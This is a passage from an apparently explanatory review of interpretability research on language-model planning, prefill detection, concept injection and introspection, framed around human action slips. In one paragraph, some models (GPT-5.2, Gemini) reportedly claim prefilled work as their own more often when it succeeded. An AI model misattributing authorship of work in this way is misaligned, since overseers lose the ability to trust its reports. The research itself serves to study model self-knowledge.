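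In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of this kind in rhyming couplets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that when they changed a model's representation of the rhyme word it was going to use, both the rhyme and the words before it changed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which suppressing the representation of a later word must remove that word, change the next word the model produces, and change at least one word between them.

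Some models represent a later word without using the representation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined the line break, where a model might prepare what comes next. Several models had information there that could have served as a plan, but only one, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it. The others, including Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word before the break, which in a couplet is the word the next line has to rhyme with. Unused information of this kind isn't a goal, just as a standard that a program stores but never acts on isn't one.

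A model's plans can also be short or unsettled. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that on text generated from grammar rules, a model's early computations mainly concerned the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, they contained more information about the second intermediate step than the first. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reported that signs of planning weakened steeply with distance but became much stronger as the model's own output accumulated. An odd word near the start of an answer may therefore not depart from any plan, because the model may not have settled on one yet.

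### Replacing the stored topic

G. and Lindsey also tested whether a stored topic affects what a model says about its own answer. They told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant model made by Meta, that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer a request and then say whether its answer had been prefilled.

While the model did this, the researchers replaced its stored results for the user's request with those from a different request. In one version, the model freely chose a food and wrote about it, and the researchers then swapped in the stored results for "Describe haggis". In the other, they began the answer to the open request with text about haggis and made the same swap, so that the stored topic matched the inserted text.

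| What happened before the swap | Verdict without the swap | Verdict with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose its own topic | Not prefilled | Prefilled in all eight domains, for at least one timing of the swap |
| The researchers inserted a topic | Prefilled, with probability 0.56–0.99 | Probability below 0.01 in four of five domains, and 0.16 in the fifth |

In the first test, a swap at the very start of the answer worked in five of the eight domains. The second test used only the five domains in which short prefills reliably triggered detection.

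The verdict changed even when the swap came after the model had finished answering, just before it began to assess its answer. In that case, the answer and its stored results were exactly the same as without the swap. This is good evidence that the model compares the answer with something stored at the words of the user's request, and does so only when it needs a verdict.

The model could simply be comparing its answer with the request. The stored results for "Describe haggis" carry information about what the user asked for, as well as any topic the model has chosen. After the swap, an essay about apples is a strange reply to a request about haggis. The model could call the essay prefilled because of that mismatch, without checking what it had earlier intended to write. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the chosen topic without changing the request. Lindsey's bread experiment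 comes closer to this, because the words of the request stayed the same.

### Recognising text without reporting it

A model can also respond differently to its own text when no one has asked about it. G. and Lindsey gave each of five assistant models the answers that all five had written, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters and 0.1–0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

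Part of this effect seems to come from surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token was under the model's own prediction. The researchers found directions in the model's activations that track surprise. Pushing the activations towards higher surprise raised the entropy of what followed, while pushing them along directions that track entropy itself barely changed it.

To test whether the model also uses surprise to decide if its answer was prefilled, the researchers split the effect of the topic swap into a part that lay along the surprise and entropy directions and a part that did not. Only the second part changed the verdict, and it reproduced the full effect. So, at least in this task, a model's spoken verdict and its change in confidence rely on different mechanisms. Typists also seem to register errors in two separate ways.

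G. and Lindsey caution that they ran some of the experiments on a single model, and that all their models were well behind the most capable ones. Their prompts were simple, and they did not test long tasks in which a model's own text alternates with documents and the output of other programs. They also don't know how a model works out that a text is its own. It might compare the text with a stored topic or recognise its own style.

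In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice text inserted into their output. They asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text favouring the option the model had not chosen. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged unaltered text. With the most effective prompting, it caught 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

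Opus 4.5 also often went back to its usual preference without identifying the insertion, doing so in 28% of cases when the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply. When they inserted only the start of an answer, the opposite was more common, and the model flagged the text as foreign but went along with it in 28% of cases. Across all the models, whether a model flagged the text was almost unrelated to whether it changed course (*r* = 0.08). A mismatch in style mainly affected flagging, and a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether the model changed course.

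Some clues were even more superficial. In records of programming tasks, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the text. Other models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim a piece of work as their own if it had succeeded. A model's statement that it didn't write something is therefore weak evidence that it checked the text against an earlier intention, unless the experimenter has ruled out such clues.

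### Do such reports depend on content?

A related dispute concerns what models can report about changes to their activations. In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

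Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect a disturbance without identifying it. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, Qwen reported an injection about as often but named the right concept much less often, particularly when the injection was in a later layer.

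A model that reports a disturbance may still be unable to tell where it came from. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used prompts to push four open models towards a concept without directly altering their activations. The models often mistook this for an injection, even when instructed to distinguish the two. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that a general shift in a model's output could fully explain its success on yes-or-no questions about injections.

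Other results suggest that models can detect more than whether a disturbance occurred. The model in *Detecting the Disturbance* could also identify which of ten sentences the researchers had disturbed, though only when they injected the concept in an early layer. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models by injecting concepts at one of ten positions in a text. Three models identified the right position in 44–66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The models could not locate random changes of the same size, so they were not just responding to the size of the disturbance.

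*Latent Introspection* (2026) injected one of nine concepts into a language model, stopped the injection, and then asked the model about it. The model's output probabilities contained up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept had been injected, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection could make a concept more likely to come up later without the model recognising the injection.

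Even if models are poor at naming injected concepts, the bread experiment shows that the content of an injected concept affects whether the model disowns the word. Injecting the concept of bread had a larger effect than injecting a random concept. A mechanism that registered only that something was unusual would have responded to both in the same way.

Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model has a state representing another of its states, such as "my normal representation was manipulated". A simple rule that reported an injection whenever some activation passed a threshold would not show self-knowledge. But a system can catch errors without self-knowledge. In the conflict model of human error detection, for example, detecting an error requires only two competing responses. A language model could likewise compare a word with an earlier prediction and disown the word without any further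 state that represents the prediction as its own.

### Errors of the model's own

In the prefill experiments, someone other than the model chose the wrong word, whereas the fish-store driver missed the exit himself. The experiments may still be relevant to slips despite this difference.

For one kind of error, though, the difference hardly matters. The random draw that picks a token happens outside the network and leaves no trace except the token. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 8% and the draw picks it, the network's later computations are the same as if a researcher had typed "Sydney" at that point. A model that disowns an inserted word would therefore also disown the same word if it had come up by chance in the same place. (If it went on to say that someone else must have written the word, it would be wrong.)

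G. and Lindsey studied the effect of such draws on the next prediction. They took a fixed text, added one token from the model's own list of possibilities, ranging from likely to unlikely, and measured how the entropy changed. The result was roughly

Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*,

where *S* is the surprise of the added token, −log *p*, and *H* is the entropy before it. The fraction (*S* − *H*)/*H* compares the token's surprise with the average surprise the model should expect. The constant *a* gives the strength of the effect, and *β* is the change when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. In chats *β* was strongly negative, so the model tended to become more certain as it went on, but an unusually surprising token pushed its uncertainty up.

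The added tokens were not necessarily mistakes, since "lived" can be a good continuation even if "were" is more likely. But the formula shows which errors this mechanism could detect. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model writes "Sydney". The probabilities below are invented.

| | An unlucky draw | A familiar answer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Canberra" | 90% | 8% |
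| Probability of "Sydney" | 8% | 90% |
| Entropy before the answer | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Surprise of "Sydney" | 2.53 | 0.11 |
| (*S* − *H*)/*H* | +5.7 | −0.7 |

After the unlucky draw, surprise is far above the expected level. When the familiar answer takes over, surprise is below that level because the network predicted "Sydney". This second case resembles the driver's slip. Measuring surprise doesn't reveal the error, just as comparing predicted and actual movement doesn't reveal the driver's error at the exit. To catch the error, the model would need to have kept the information that the capital is Canberra and to compare its answer with that.

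Models can contain correct information that doesn't determine their answer. In the trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied that a concept had been injected, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without an injection, though "yes" may never have been the more likely answer. The last layers then suppressed this increase. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a path by which an injected concept normally suppresses late components of the network. According to Zou and colleagues, these components produce the default answer, "no".

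Zou and colleagues deliberately produced a similar failure. They found one group of components that influenced whether a model reported a position and another that influenced which position it reported. When they reset the first group to its normal state, the model often answered that nothing had changed, even though the second group still carried information about the position.

A wrong "no" in these experiments looks a little like a capture error, because the model gives a default answer although its network has information against it. But researchers created the disturbance that the information was about, and in Zou's experiment they also caused the failure. It is also unclear whether the default displaced a goal of answering correctly or the information was too weak.

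Singh and colleagues describe experiments by Steinmetz Yalon and others that come closer to everyday use. In these, a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the text in its prompt supports Rome. If the user had asked for the answer given in the text and the model wrote "Paris", a familiar answer would have displaced the requested one. The experiments instead tested whether a model can report how strongly it represents each answer. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the place names did at least as well as the model, so the model's success did not show that it was inspecting its own states.

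The most slip-like example comes from Lindsey's injection experiment. When Lindsey injected the concept of amphitheatres into a late layer, the model in one trial first denied any injected thought, then continued, "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters – wait, that's odd." The model produced the word without any inserted text, in a sentence about something else, and then remarked on it, much like the speaker who said "Chinee—Japa—Mexican food". However, Lindsey had injected the concept and told the model to look out for injected thoughts.

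These findings bear on the conditions for a machine slip as follows.

| Condition | Evidence in language models | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A stored goal that guides the output | Planned rhymes shape the words before them; assistants seem to lean towards a topic before they write | Many models have plan-like information that they don't use |
| A way of producing output that doesn't need the goal at every step | Most models in *Where's the Plan?* wrote the next line without using the information at the line break | The same models were not shown to have a goal that this route could bypass |
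| A departure while the goal is still in place | Inserted words and injected concepts | A departure that the model produces by itself |

The first condition has the strongest support. The second has some, but it comes from models in which the stored information did not act as a plan. The prefill experiments imitate the third condition. Because of how sampling works, they imitate an unlucky draw very closely, but they don't imitate a habit taking over, since the model was unlikely to produce the inserted words itself.

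Researchers could test this with a request that differs slightly from a very common one. For example, they might ask a model to write a well-known rhyme with a different last word, and check that changing the model's representation of the new word changes the line. They would then have the model write the line many times without intervening, and select the attempts that ended in the familiar word. If the new word was still represented just before the error, and the model corrected itself when asked whether it had meant to write the familiar word, its slip would closely resemble that of the driver who pulls into his driveway and remembers the fish.
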